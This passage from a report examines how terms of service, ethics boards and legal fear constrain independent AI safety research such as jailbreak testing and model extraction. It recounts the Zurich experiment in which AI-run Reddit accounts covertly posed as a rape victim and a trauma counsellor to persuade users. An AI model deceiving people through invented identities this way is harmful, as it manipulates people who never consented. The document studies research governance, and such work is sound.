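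| Scraping and automation | Anthropic (2025) forbids scraping and, outside its API, nearly all automated access. OpenAI (2023) forbade automated extraction of output except through its API. | Evaluation of deployed systems, model extraction |
| Competing models | OpenAI (2023), Google (2025) and Anthropic (2025) forbid using their services or output to develop competing models. Meta forbade using Llama 2 (2023) to improve other language models but dropped that rule for Llama 3.1 (2024). | Model extraction, and any study that trains a model on another's answers |
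| Accounts | Anthropic (2025) requires correct account details and forbids sharing an account. Rules on platform abuse (2025) often forbid getting around a ban. | Any study that needs an account, especially after a suspension |
| Research exception | OpenAI (2024) protected "academic model safety research". Anthropic and Meta (2024) protected security research only. | Jailbreak testing, evaluation of deployed systems |

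The ban on bypassing safeguards describes a jailbreak test almost exactly. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the companies' terms would prohibit research on breaching guardrails, which they consider important. Anthropic's terms add a broader rule against conduct the company reasonably believes exposes it to harm, "including reputational harms". A successful jailbreak can embarrass a developer even if the tester hurts nobody, so this rule could cover a careful study as well as a malicious one.

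Bans on developing competing models can also restrict academic work. In March 2023, Stanford researchers built a small model called Alpaca by training one of Meta's open-weight Llama models on answers from ChatGPT. OpenAI's terms that month forbade using output to develop competing models, though it is debatable whether a university's research model competes with a commercial chatbot. Anthropic's wording is harder to interpret. It forbids developing competing products, "including to develop or train" any AI models. A team that trained a detector of harmful text on Claude's answers might be in breach if the clause covers every model, but not if it covers only Claude's rivals.

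Researchers who evaluate deployed systems often want to test the chatbot that the public uses, including any filters and instructions the company has added. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid running a script on that product without permission. Researchers without permission can type the prompts by hand, which limits the sample, or use the API, where the model may behave differently.

Some restrictions concern the subject of a study more than its method. According to Davidson and colleagues, Anthropic forbids building systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. OpenAI forbids classifying people by social behaviour or personal traits, and requires its approval for national security uses, although the terms did not link to a way to request it. Organisations are already piloting AI in job interviews and police interviews. An academic who tries to reproduce such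 a system to test how well it works may break the same rule as a company that sells one.

Data audits are the least exposed of the four kinds, since they may not need an account.

### The 2024 baseline

Longpre and colleagues reviewed the published policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They recorded whether each company met a set of criteria fully, partly or not at all for its main system, and linked to their evidence.

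| Criterion | Companies that met it fully or partly |
|---|---|
| Access to more than the model's final answers | OpenAI, Meta |
| Bug bounty (payment for reporting security flaws) | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| Legal safe harbour (a promise not to sue good-faith researchers) | OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all in part |
| Details of how the company enforces its usage policy | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Reasons given to users for enforcement | Google and Inflection, both in part |
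| Appeals against enforcement | OpenAI, Inflection, Midjourney |

OpenAI and Meta also gave researchers special access, and Anthropic had a limited early-access programme. Cohere had no formal safe harbour, but its usage policy allowed "intentional stress testing" provided the tester reported any violating output immediately and used it only to document the attack. Of the seven companies, Cohere came closest to permitting jailbreak tests in the usage policy itself.

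The safe harbours gave researchers limited protection. Anthropic's and Meta's mainly covered traditional security problems such as unauthorised account access, although Meta's also included attacks that extract training data from Llama 2. Both companies reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher was acting in good faith, so they could decide afterwards that someone who had followed every published condition had not acted in good faith. OpenAI widened its safe harbour to cover academic work on model safety after reading a draft of the paper, but its exact scope remained unclear.

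Longpre and colleagues are AI evaluators who wanted companies to adopt stronger protections, but anyone could check most of their table against the published policies. The table covers what companies promised, so a company that published a good appeals policy would still have scored well even if it handled appeals slowly.

Some of the rules have since become more favorable to researchers. Anthropic's 2025 terms refer users to a process for appealing suspensions, which the 2024 review had not found. Midjourney removed a threat to "come find You" and collect money from users who knowingly infringed copyright, after researchers complained that it discouraged tests for copyright infringement. Meta dropped its ban on using Llama's output to improve other models, but two months later its Llama 3.2 policy prohibited circumventing safety measures, with no exception for good-faith research. Davidson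 and colleagues reviewed November 2025 terms and still found enough obstacles to propose a standard "Research Use" addendum.

### What a breach can cost

The most likely penalty for breaking the terms is losing the account. Anthropic may suspend access at any time without notice, accepts no liability for doing so, and generally gives no refunds. ConductAtlas's summary of the usage policy also lists milder steps, such as warning a user or slowing down their access. Anthropic can act on a suspected violation. Losing access can also disrupt a laboratory's unrelated work if it uses the same account.

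Jailbreak testing may also alert the company to the flaws being studied. Anthropic may use conversations that its systems flag for safety review to train models and improve detection, even if the user has opted out of training. The company could therefore fix a flaw before the researcher has finished measuring it, which would benefit users but complicate the study.

A lawsuit for breach of contract is a more remote risk, partly because the company would struggle to prove a loss. Courts normally set contract damages at the sum that would put the company where it would have been if the researcher had followed the terms. If a researcher pays $200 to send jailbreak prompts through an API, the company would have missed a $200 sale without those prompts and saved the cost of computing the answers. It might claim for staff time or for customers who left after bad publicity, but it would have to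 show that the breach caused those losses, and customers may have left because of the flaw the prompts exposed.

Copying a model could cause the company that owns it a larger loss. If a team released a free model trained on the company's model's answers, the company could try to prove that paying customers had switched to it. The judgment against hiQ shows that a contract claim over data can be expensive, but hiQ was a business that depended on the data it scraped.

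Indemnity clauses could make a small claim costly. Newman and Sawicki found them in virtually all of the terms they studied. Anthropic's clause requires the user to cover the company's losses and reasonable legal fees from any "breach or alleged breach". A court might limit such a clause to claims brought by outsiders, but the clause could still matter to a researcher who tests whether a model reproduces copyrighted work, since the copyright owner might sue the company over the output. Anthropic caps its own liability to the user at $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater.

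A substantial majority of the terms in Newman and Sawicki's sample also required disputes to be heard in the provider's home jurisdiction. Of the terms sampled, 51% contained arbitration clauses, which usually keep a dispute out of court, compared with 66% in an earlier survey of online terms in general. xAI requires disputes to be heard in Texas, so a British doctoral student would face travel and foreign legal fees before anyone considered the merits.

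### Whom the contract binds

When a student opens a personal Claude account, the student, not the university, is the party to the contract. Similarly, under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, a person enters a contract for ChatGPT by confirming acceptance or simply by using the service. Terms for a product meant for work can also bind the individual. OpenAI's *Teacher Access Terms* (2026) are an agreement between the company and the individual teacher, at a school or university, and include an arbitration clause.

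A campus licence can make the university, rather than the student, liable for breaking the terms. The customer terms that Anthropic offers through the reseller Carahsoft forbid the "Customer" to train competing models, reverse engineer the service or duplicate it. If the university is the customer, the company's contract claim is against the university, and the student faces campus discipline instead. One student's breach could also put the whole campus's access at risk, so administrators have a reason to take an interest in the work.

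If someone opens a personal account with a university email address, Anthropic may link it to the university's own account. An administrator may then be able to monitor and control the personal account and read its prompts and answers. Anthropic promises to notify the user before linking the account, but may not do so if the university has already warned its users. A student who thought such an account kept a jailbreak study away from the university's lawyers could find that the university can read every prompt.

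OpenAI and Anthropic both put their APIs under business terms, so the problem of professors accepting terms without authority to bind the university arises here too. If the university has paid the bills, the company might argue that the university approved the contract anyway.

Some researchers may not be bound by a company's terms of service. Courts generally enforce terms that a user must click to accept, but not terms that are only posted on a website. A federal court in California rejected Meta's contract claim against Bright Data, which had scraped public pages without logging in. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, so a student who receives a dataset of chatbot answers from someone else, and never queries the chatbot, has probably made no promise to the developer about how to use them.

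### Whether courts would enforce the bans

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that many of these clauses would fail in court. They reason that a developer probably has no copyright in the text its model generates, because US copyright requires a human author. It may have none in the model's weights either, because an automated training process sets them and they are purely functional. A developer that cannot sue for copyright infringement has to rely on the contract.

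The contract may then conflict with federal copyright law, which overrides, or "preempts", state-law claims that would recreate copyright where Congress chose not to grant it. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California held that X could not use contract and tort law to stop a company from copying posts that belonged to X's users. Henderson and Lemley see a close parallel when an AI company disclaims ownership of its model's answers but forbids people to train on them. They add that such bans restrict competition, which gives courts a separate public-policy reason not to enforce them.

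Bans on reverse engineering are also open to challenge, because trade secret law expressly permits reverse engineering and courts disagree on whether a contract can forbid it. The outcome could depend on which court hears the case. The Fifth Circuit covers Texas, where xAI wants its disputes heard. In *Vault v. Quaid* (1988), it refused to apply a state law that would have enforced a contractual ban on taking software apart. The Seventh Circuit, based in Chicago, has been much more willing to enforce contracts over material that copyright does not protect.

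A court is less likely to find that copyright law overrides a ban on harmful use, such as impersonating people or writing malicious code, because such a ban protects something other than the right to copy. A ban on bypassing safeguards seems closer to a ban on harmful use than to a ban on competition. If so, a jailbreak tester has a weaker defence than someone who copies a model, even though the copying may cost the company far more.

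All this remains a prediction. The article, published in 2025, says that no model developer was then known to have sought damages or a court order to enforce such terms. Developers have a reason to hesitate, since they train their own models on scraped websites, and a ruling that strengthened online terms could help the owners of those websites sue them.

A company can close an account without going to court, as Henderson and Lemley acknowledge. They note that terms are more enforceable in practice for closed models than for open-weight ones. A suspended researcher would have to sue, under a contract that lets the company withdraw the service. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it, which is one reason safety researchers often choose Llama, according to Longpre and colleagues.

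An unenforceable clause can also deter people who never test it. Newman and Sawicki cite research showing that such terms still frighten people after the law makes them void, and Henderson and Lemley cite work showing that people feel obliged to keep contracts that no court would enforce. A cautious contracts office has even less reason to rely on the argument that the terms are unenforceable, because approving an extraction study that they forbid would mean taking a risk on a question that appeals courts disagree about.

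### Rules that companies do not enforce

Companies don't enforce many of their rules. Several developers restrict using their models for medical, legal or financial advice, but Henderson and his colleagues found that the models answered such questions anyway. Between 25 December 2025 and early January 2026, users of xAI's Grok generated at least 20,000 sexualised images, including images of children, which xAI's terms forbid. xAI had said it would suspend offenders, but Davidson and colleagues had seen no real intervention by the time they wrote.

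Enforcement can also be sudden. In 2024, OpenAI closed the account of a developer who had built a chatbot imitating a presidential candidate. That year it also threatened to ban users who tried to trick a model into revealing its hidden reasoning. Outsiders do not know how closely companies monitor prompts or how they choose whom to suspend.

A clause shows what a company may do to a researcher, but it is poor evidence of how often the company acts or whom the clause deters. Longpre and colleagues describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, and much of the red teaming they knew of used OpenAI's models despite the ban. The Stanford team also built Alpaca despite similar restrictions.

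## What ethics review covers and what it stops

Ethics boards protect the people a study might harm. A persuasion experiment may therefore need their approval even if it complies with every contract, and a jailbreak test may not need it even if it clearly breaks a developer's terms.

### What counts as human subjects research

In the United States, most ethics review follows the Common Rule, a set of regulations that many federal agencies share. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), the Common Rule applies to research on human subjects that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, point out that universities generally require the same approval even when no federal money is involved.

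Whether the rule covers a project depends on the definitions of "research" and "human subject." Marshall University defines research for its staff as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A university that tests a chatbot only to decide whether to buy it is probably not doing research by this definition. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines a human subject as "a living individual about whom an investigator" conducts research. The investigator must either get information by interacting with that person or intervening in their life, or use private information that identifies them.

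Most model testing falls outside the rule because it produces information about a model. A researcher who sends 10,000 jailbreak prompts and counts the refusals is interacting with software, as is one who calculates a model's size from its answers. Even a study that elicits instructions for making a nerve agent could involve no human subjects, because the rule's coverage doesn't depend on how dangerous the answers are.

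Studies that involve people may still be exempt from most of the rule's requirements. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exempt research* (2020) limits this to projects that involve people only in ways covered by its listed categories. The categories most useful to AI researchers cover surveys and interviews, harmless behavioural experiments on consenting adults, and some reuse of existing data. According to Northern Illinois University, researchers can qualify a survey for exemption by showing that disclosing the answers would not expose participants to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects or reputation.

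The text published by the Social Security Administration gives playing an online game and solving puzzles under noise as examples of exempt behavioural experiments. A study that deceives people about its purpose is exempt only if they agreed beforehand to be unaware of that purpose or misled about it. SACHRP's *Attachment B* (2017), guidance from a federal advisory committee, explains that board review is likely to add little protection when the risk is low and people have agreed in advance. Many universities do not let researchers declare their own studies exempt, so exempt studies usually still require paperwork.

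### AI safety studies that involve people

Some kinds of safety research clearly study people, and others could go either way.

| Study | Likely position under the Common Rule |
|---|---|
| Researchers write jailbreak prompts and record the model's answers | Outside |
| Paid red teamers attack a model, and the team analyses only the model's answers | Arguably outside |
| The team also surveys the red teamers about distress or background | Inside, possibly exempt |
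| A chatbot tries to change the views of consenting adults | Inside, often exempt |
| Beginners attempt a hazardous task with or without AI help | Inside, probably with fuller review |
| The team analyses private records that identify people | Inside, possibly exempt |

Under the Common Rule, whether someone is a human subject depends on whom the data is about. Red teamers may read the same violent or sexual material whether or not anyone surveys them, but a laboratory that doesn't survey them could reasonably conclude that it has no human subjects. A careful laboratory would offer breaks and counselling anyway, though the Common Rule may not require them.

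Trials with beginners are easier to classify because they measure the participants' own performance. A team might randomly give half of the beginners a chatbot and measure how many in each group complete a laboratory procedure. If the procedure could injure someone or teach a dangerous skill, the team could hardly call the experiment harmless. The team could use a safe procedure that needs similar skills instead, but the result would be weaker evidence about the dangerous one.

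Ethics boards have exempted or approved persuasion experiments. MIT's board exempted the research in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), which used AI to argue for false beliefs. Participants consented, learned beforehand that the information might be inaccurate, and received corrections before leaving if the AI had argued for a conspiracy. An Oxford ethics committee and the UK AI Security Institute's Research Assurance Board approved the research in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Its participants consented but did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

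Even studies of covert persuasion can be exempt. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it. For eight weeks, it quietly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Boards at Yale and Columbia deemed the study exempt. The covert arguments moved support for a basic income by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

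Studies of public posts often fall outside ethics review in the United States because the posts are not private information. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 count in which only 13.9% of studies using Reddit data mentioned a term such as "institutional review board". Some of the others may have been reviewed without mentioning it.

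### Ethics committees and data law in Europe

Sri Ramulu and colleagues explain that outside the United States, ethics review may be optional or required only for research with certain funding. Some countries have no equivalent of an IRB for computer science. A European committee's advice may also not be binding, which mattered in Zurich.

Data protection law partly fills that gap. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people even if they posted it publicly. Researchers need a legal basis for using it, which need not be consent. The law gives extra protection to data about ethnicity and political opinions, but relaxes some rules for research with proper safeguards. A study of public posts that an American board would not need to review can therefore raise serious legal questions in Europe, and a regulator can pursue them whatever an ethics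 committee decided.

### The University of Zurich's Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, AI-run accounts joined debates on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People there post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three versions of the experiment. In one, the AI saw only the post. In another, it also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a second model had guessed from their past posts. The third used a model trained on comments that had won deltas.

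For each post, the system drafted 16 replies, an AI judge picked the best and an account posted it after a random delay. The researchers said they checked every comment for harm. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed a personal identity or experience. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* printed the prompt for guessing users' traits, which included the false statement that the users had given informed consent.

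A faculty ethics committee had considered the plan in April 2024, along with three other proposed studies that did not involve AI bots. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not binding, and the researchers went ahead without telling users and broke the forum's ban on AI comments. Their summary nonetheless said that the university's ethics committee had approved the study.

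The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it ended. The moderators complained to the university and informed users on 26 April. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but at first defended publication, calling the risks "minimal" and the insights important. Reddit's chief lawyer then announced "formal legal demands". The researchers decided not to publish and later apologised.

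It remained unclear who was responsible. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the university said the researchers were responsible and that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling of users but did not yet know whether to investigate the university or individuals.

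The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. Personalised comments won deltas 18% of the time, compared with 3% for a human baseline. But the researchers excluded posts that users later deleted, which left 478 of 1,061 posts, so the figures may not describe the forum as a whole.

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, says a committee can sometimes waive consent when the risk is low, no other method is available and the knowledge gained is worth it. Researchers must also tell participants afterwards and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would have required the Reddit moderators' permission too, but might not have foreseen that the AI would pose as an abuse victim. If a committee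 reviews only the plan, it cannot judge the comments a model will later write.

### The University of Minnesota's Linux patches

Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu tested whether someone could slip security flaws into Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet, through small changes that looked helpful. Volunteers and company engineers review such changes, called patches, before accepting them. In August 2020 the researchers sent patches under false names. Three contained bugs, and a fourth was meant to but turned out to be valid. According to IEEE S&P (2021), a leading security conference that had accepted their paper, reviewers rejected all three buggy patches, though not necessarily because of the bugs.

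The paper scored in the top 5% of submissions. One reviewer briefly raised an ethical concern, but the others did not pursue it. When the authors tweeted the abstract in November 2020, other researchers objected that the Linux developers were unwitting human subjects. The conference chairs asked the authors to consult their IRB, which decided after the experiment that it was not human subjects research. The chairs then kept the paper in the programme.

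The definition partly supports that decision, because the researchers could say they were studying how a project reviews code, rather than the reviewers. But they deceived people and took up their time to do it. The conference later examined the IRB documents and concluded that the researchers had given the board too little detail about the experiment, so a fuller description might have led to a different decision.

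In April 2021, patches from an unrelated project by the same group revived the dispute. A senior Linux maintainer banned the whole university from contributing, as reported in Slashdot's *University of Minnesota Researchers Send Apology to Linux Kernel Mailing List*. The conference's programme committee found that the paper violated accepted ethical principles and that a simulated project would have been at least as informative and much less risky. The researchers withdrew the paper before the committee could vote on retracting it. In the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the department called the project "inappropriately designed" and apologised for the extra work it had caused.

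### The Princeton and Radboud emails

Jonker's *Ethics in CS research* pairs the Linux case with another failure from the same year. Researchers at Princeton and Radboud University in the Netherlands wanted to know how websites handle requests under the GDPR and the CCPA, California's privacy law. They sent emails from invented people asking how each site would process a request for personal data. Some emails cited the law and a deadline for replying.

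Princeton's IRB had decided that the study was not human subjects research because its questions were about websites' procedures. But a person had to read each email, and some recipients ran small blogs or hobby sites. Several thought the email was the first step in a lawsuit, and some sought legal advice. After complaints spread in December 2021, the lead researcher, Jonathan Mayer, apologised, stopped the study and promised to delete the replies.

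The two American boards both treated a study of an organisation as if it did not affect the people who answer on its behalf. AI researchers could easily repeat the mistake. If a team tests a company's customer-service chatbot with an invented complaint, the chatbot may pass the complaint to an employee. A team that reports fake abuse to test an AI moderation system may use up human moderators' time.

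### Whether boards became stricter

After the scandal, Zurich's ethics committee announced a stricter process and said it would coordinate with online communities before experiments on them. The Minnesota researchers Lu, Wu and Pakki (2021) promised in *An open letter to the Linux community* to consult community leaders and to meet the community's expectations as well as the IRB's requirements. Neither promise shows how many later studies a board has changed or refused.

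A later experiment suggests what a stricter review might require. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* tested whether papers written by AI could pass peer review at a workshop. Like the Linux study, it used other people's reviewing time to test a system, but the conference's leaders cooperated. Reviewers knew that a few submissions came from an AI, though not which ones, and they could opt out. The researchers withdrew all the AI papers afterwards. An ethics board at the University of British Columbia approved the plan. This was a different board from the Linux study's, so the case does not show that any board changed its standards.

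However, more than a year after the Reddit scandal, two American boards exempted Velez and colleagues' covert persuasion experiment from full review. The important difference is that its participants had signed up to use a research chatbot, while the Reddit users had not agreed to anything.

### Experiments by companies

A company that pays for its own research usually falls outside the Common Rule. The rule applies if a federal agency funds the work, and a university partner may have to seek approval for its own part. Separate federal rules apply to trials of medical products, which can include medical AI. Otherwise, a developer can give two groups of users different versions of a chatbot and compare how the groups behave without seeking an outside board's approval, as long as it obeys privacy law, consumer law and its own terms of service.

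In a study that drew wide criticism in 2014, Facebook covertly changed what thousands of people saw in their newsfeeds to test the effect on their moods. A Cornell professor worked on the research, but Cornell's IRB decided that no review was necessary because Facebook had run the experiment itself and the professor had seen only the results. Facebook later set up an internal review process, and Microsoft also has a review board for its research. Companies can decide for themselves which product tests go to such boards, and outsiders rarely learn what the boards refuse.

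The difference matters for persuasion research. Velez and colleagues warn that a company could alter a chatbot's hidden instructions to steer what millions of users believe. To study that risk, they had to build a chatbot, recruit users and pay them to hold at least ten conversations a week. A developer could run a similar test on its existing customers at far lower cost. It could also use recorded data, as OpenAI did when it tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of r/ChangeMyView. The forum's moderators considered that test better than the Zurich experiment because it did not involve unwitting people.

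### Conferences as a second check

The clearest tightening of ethics review has come from conferences. After the Linux case, IEEE S&P added ethics questions to its forms and set up a committee to examine papers that authors or reviewers flagged, even if an IRB had approved the work. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues studied the rules of the four top security conferences and interviewed 20 researchers, nine of whom cited the Linux paper as a reason for the change. By early 2026, USENIX Security, IEEE S&P and NDSS had central ethics committees, while CCS left ethical questions to the chairs of its subject tracks.

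USENIX Security went furthest, requiring an ethics section in every paper in 2025. In the first submission round, the conference rejected more than 20% of papers, mainly because they lacked the section. That figure reflects how many authors failed to notice or follow a new rule, not how many studies were unethical. Some interviewees feared that more rules would encourage box-ticking, with authors asking a chatbot to write the section.

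The mandatory section covers AI studies that an IRB never reviews. Researchers writing a jailbreak paper, for example, must consider whether publishing the prompts would help attackers and whether to warn the developer first. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, instead used a checklist in 2025. Authors answered whether they had followed its code of ethics and, if they had studied people or paid crowdworkers, answered questions about pay, risks and board approval. Reviewers can refer a paper to specialist ethics reviewers.

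Conference committees seldom stop a paper outright. Hantke and colleagues report that committees at security conferences make recommendations and programme chairs decide. At the language-technology conference NAACL (2021), reviewers and area chairs flagged about 150 papers for ethics review. Seven received conditional acceptance on ethical grounds, and the conference eventually rejected one of them.

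### Delays, refusals and whom boards protect

No comparable count exists for university boards, so the best evidence about them concerns delay. NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) says that getting a study protocol through an IRB may take up to several months. Sri Ramulu and colleagues cite earlier work that found board review slow and expensive in some cases, but caution that this may not be true of all boards. Boards may also decline to review security research or lack the expertise to review it well. If approval takes months, a company may have replaced its commercial chatbot before researchers can test it.

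Limited remits, missing details and unfamiliarity with online research explain the boards' decisions in these cases at least as well as a desire to protect the institution, which researchers often complain is the boards' purpose. A board with that motive would demand long consent forms for harmless surveys, read its remit narrowly when a project looked troublesome and become strict after bad publicity. Some of what happened fits this description, since the University of Zurich stressed that its committee's advice was not binding and promised stricter review only after the outcry. But a board intent on avoiding scandal would have examined the Linux and privacy-law studies much more closely.

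The people in these studies also had a strong claim to protection. Reddit users confided in accounts that had made up traumas, and website owners worried about being sued when no one planned to sue them. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the Zurich experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sarah Gilbert of Cornell argued that it had also harmed the forum, whose members could no longer trust that they were debating people.

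Better review would not necessarily have stopped the research. Velez and colleagues studied covert persuasion with volunteers, and the Linux researchers could have used a simulated project. These alternatives can change the research question, since volunteers on a research platform may behave differently from strangers on a forum. They also cost more, so a doctoral student without a large grant might drop the idea.

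The Zurich committee's advice to comply fully with Reddit's rules could affect far more studies if other committees copied it. American IRBs generally leave a website's terms to the lawyers. A committee that treated every breach of terms as an ethical failing would object to tests for discrimination that use fake accounts and to most jailbreaks of commercial chatbots, even jailbreaks that deceive nobody. Hurst's narrower reason for consulting the moderators, that they protect a community of people, does not apply to a company's ban on testing its product.

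## What researchers say deters them

A contract clause or an ethics rule stops a study only if the people planning it decide to drop it. Surveys and testimony are the most direct evidence of when that happens. They show that many researchers worry about legal action, but they are weaker evidence of how many studies that worry has stopped, and few of them cover the role universities played.

### The 2023 survey of researchers studying X

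The clearest counts of affected projects come from research on social media. In September 2023, at the request of Reuters, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which defends the right to study technology's effects on society, surveyed 167 academic and civil society researchers about X, formerly Twitter. Dang reported for Reuters that the organisers emailed the survey to the coalition's more than 300 members and to mailing lists for other academics, such as specialists in political communication.

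Of the 167 respondents, 104 (62%) named possible legal action over their data or findings as a concern. Respondents also reported 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones, 27 that had moved to another platform and 47 still under way. The cancelled, stalled and moved projects also total 104, but by coincidence. The first total counts people and the second counts projects, so the match does not show that each of the 104 concerned researchers changed a study.

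By the time researchers answered the survey, Twitter, now X, had ended free research access to its API, and the cheaper paid versions supplied less data than researchers had previously received for free. In July, the company had also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had criticised its content moderation. A majority of respondents said they had cancelled or paused work because of the API changes. The loss of affordable data therefore seems to have stopped more projects than the fear of a lawsuit did.

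Legal fear may have mattered more when researchers looked for another way to get the data. Josephine Lukito, who helped run the survey, told Columbia Journalism Review that some had considered scraping, but that Elon Musk's readiness to sue over scraping and criticism had a chilling effect. One respondent who was studying how people on X discuss rape moved the project to another platform. The researcher worried about legal risk and also doubted that data collected without the API would be scientifically valid.

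A survey would have to ask each person whether the project would have continued with free data, and whether it would have continued with a guarantee against lawsuits, to separate the two causes. The published figures give the number of worried people and the number of changed projects, but not how many of the worried people changed a project.

Samuel (2025), in *The Future of Platform Research Depends on Collective Action*, wrote that researchers had cancelled, suspended or altered over 100 studies, "with most citing fear of being sued", but Dang's report gives the API changes as the main reason for the cancellations and pauses. Lukito estimated the share of researchers worried about legal action at about 50% or slightly more, lower than the 62% that Dang's figures imply.

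The coalition surveyed researchers again for its 2025 report and received 91 responses from six continents. According to Samuel, six in ten struggled to get basic data, seven in ten had safety concerns and nearly nine in ten named funding as their biggest challenge. Samuel's examples of danger include police seizing researchers' computers in Venezuela and spyware used against Palestinian researchers. The safety figure does not measure fear of lawsuits.

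### What AI testers told their colleagues

The best-known evidence about AI testing is much less formal. For their 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues collected themes from conversations among themselves and with others who evaluate generative AI, but did not count how many people raised each one.

Researchers cited the threat of account suspension as a reason for caution. Many testers waited to see which methods others used without being punished, then copied them. Some had an incentive to study less important problems, such as testing text when offensive images posed a greater risk. Others shared findings only with close contacts, which made the work harder to reproduce and delayed public warnings. Counting only abandoned projects would miss most of these effects, because the research would still be published.

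Other themes had less to do with law. Testers thought personal connections at a company improved their chances of joining its research programme, and they disagreed about whether to warn a developer before publishing. They also had a scientific reason to prefer open-weight models. With a commercial chatbot, a tester often cannot tell whether the model itself refused a request or a separate filter blocked it.

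Longpre and colleagues warned that their sample was "imperfect" because it consisted of people who had chosen to do safety research. It excluded those who had decided against such work, had no access to the companies' systems or had given up because of legal uncertainty. Leaving them out would make the problem look smaller than it is. On the other hand, Longpre and colleagues were arguing for a safe harbour, and people who want legal protection have a reason to remember and repeat stories about needing it.

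An open letter published with the paper in March 2024 called for the same protections. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, more than 350 "leading AI researchers and advocates" signed it. The signatures show substantial support for the policy, but they are not a survey result, because people could sign without ever having tested a model and there is no count of those who read the letter and declined.

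Two later publications repeat the claim, but neither passage adds a new count of deterred researchers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites "prior work" for its statement that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2024 paper for its statement that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

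Some testers may keep quiet about a jailbreak because they fear the developer, but others may not know whom to tell, which could look like legal caution from outside. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues consulted 49 experts, 14 of them academics, between June and August 2025 while designing a form for reporting AI flaws (*FLARE-AI*, 2026). Many of the researchers did not know that reporting channels existed, or which one to use for a particular flaw. Only three of the 12 reporting systems the team examined let people report anonymously.

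One legal problem did come up in that work, which was that few of the reporting systems explained what to do when an image generator produces sexual images of children. Such images may be illegal to keep or submit, even as evidence. The consultation was meant to improve a form, so it doesn't report how many experts had avoided such tests.

### Testimony about a hesitant laboratory

The most specific account of an academic AI project is in the transcript of the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024). Shayne Longpre, then a doctoral student at MIT and lead author on the safe harbour paper, testified on 17 April 2024 in favour of the exemption that the Office later opposed. He said that he and others in his laboratory had been thinking about projects to evaluate how trustworthy OpenAI's systems were. They read OpenAI's terms and emailed the company, which never replied.

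The group was left with "lingering concerns" about liability for testing the systems in breach of the terms, and for opening a second account if OpenAI suspended the first. Longpre did not say that the laboratory had dropped the projects. He also mentioned co-authors who feared liability but still tested Midjourney, an image generator, and who lost their accounts and the money they had paid.

Steven Englund, the copyright owners' lawyer, responded to this testimony by objecting that the real obstacle was contract, not Section 1201. He thought he had heard Longpre describe a discontinued project. He had also searched the open letter and found no mention of Section 1201 or circumvention. Later in the hearing, Longpre disputed Englund's account of the letter.

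Englund's reply was a strong argument against that particular exemption, but a much weaker one against the claim that legal caution affects research, since a laboratory that hesitates over a contract is still hesitating for a legal reason. However, hesitation is the only effect the testimony establishes. The testimony also provides little evidence about universities. In Longpre's account, the researchers read the terms and contacted the company themselves, and no university lawyer or committee was involved.

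Morgan Reed, president of the app developers' association ACT, suggested that better communication could solve the problem. He said people at the hearing had contacts at Microsoft and Google and could have helped. Longpre answered that this would not work for thousands of researchers when a company might have only one or two people answering such emails. A well-connected university laboratory may therefore get permission that others cannot.

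Legal fear can also affect whether testers report flaws they have already found. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne described a situation in which a client hires testers to examine its product and they discover a flaw in the underlying model, which belongs to another company. The client has authorised the work, but the model's developer has not. Cohen said there had been "some concern" about whether to report such flaws.

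Longpre took part in the paper and the letter as well as testifying, so the three sources are not independent confirmations. They are consistent partly because they draw on the same community and experiences.

### Fear and disclosure among security researchers

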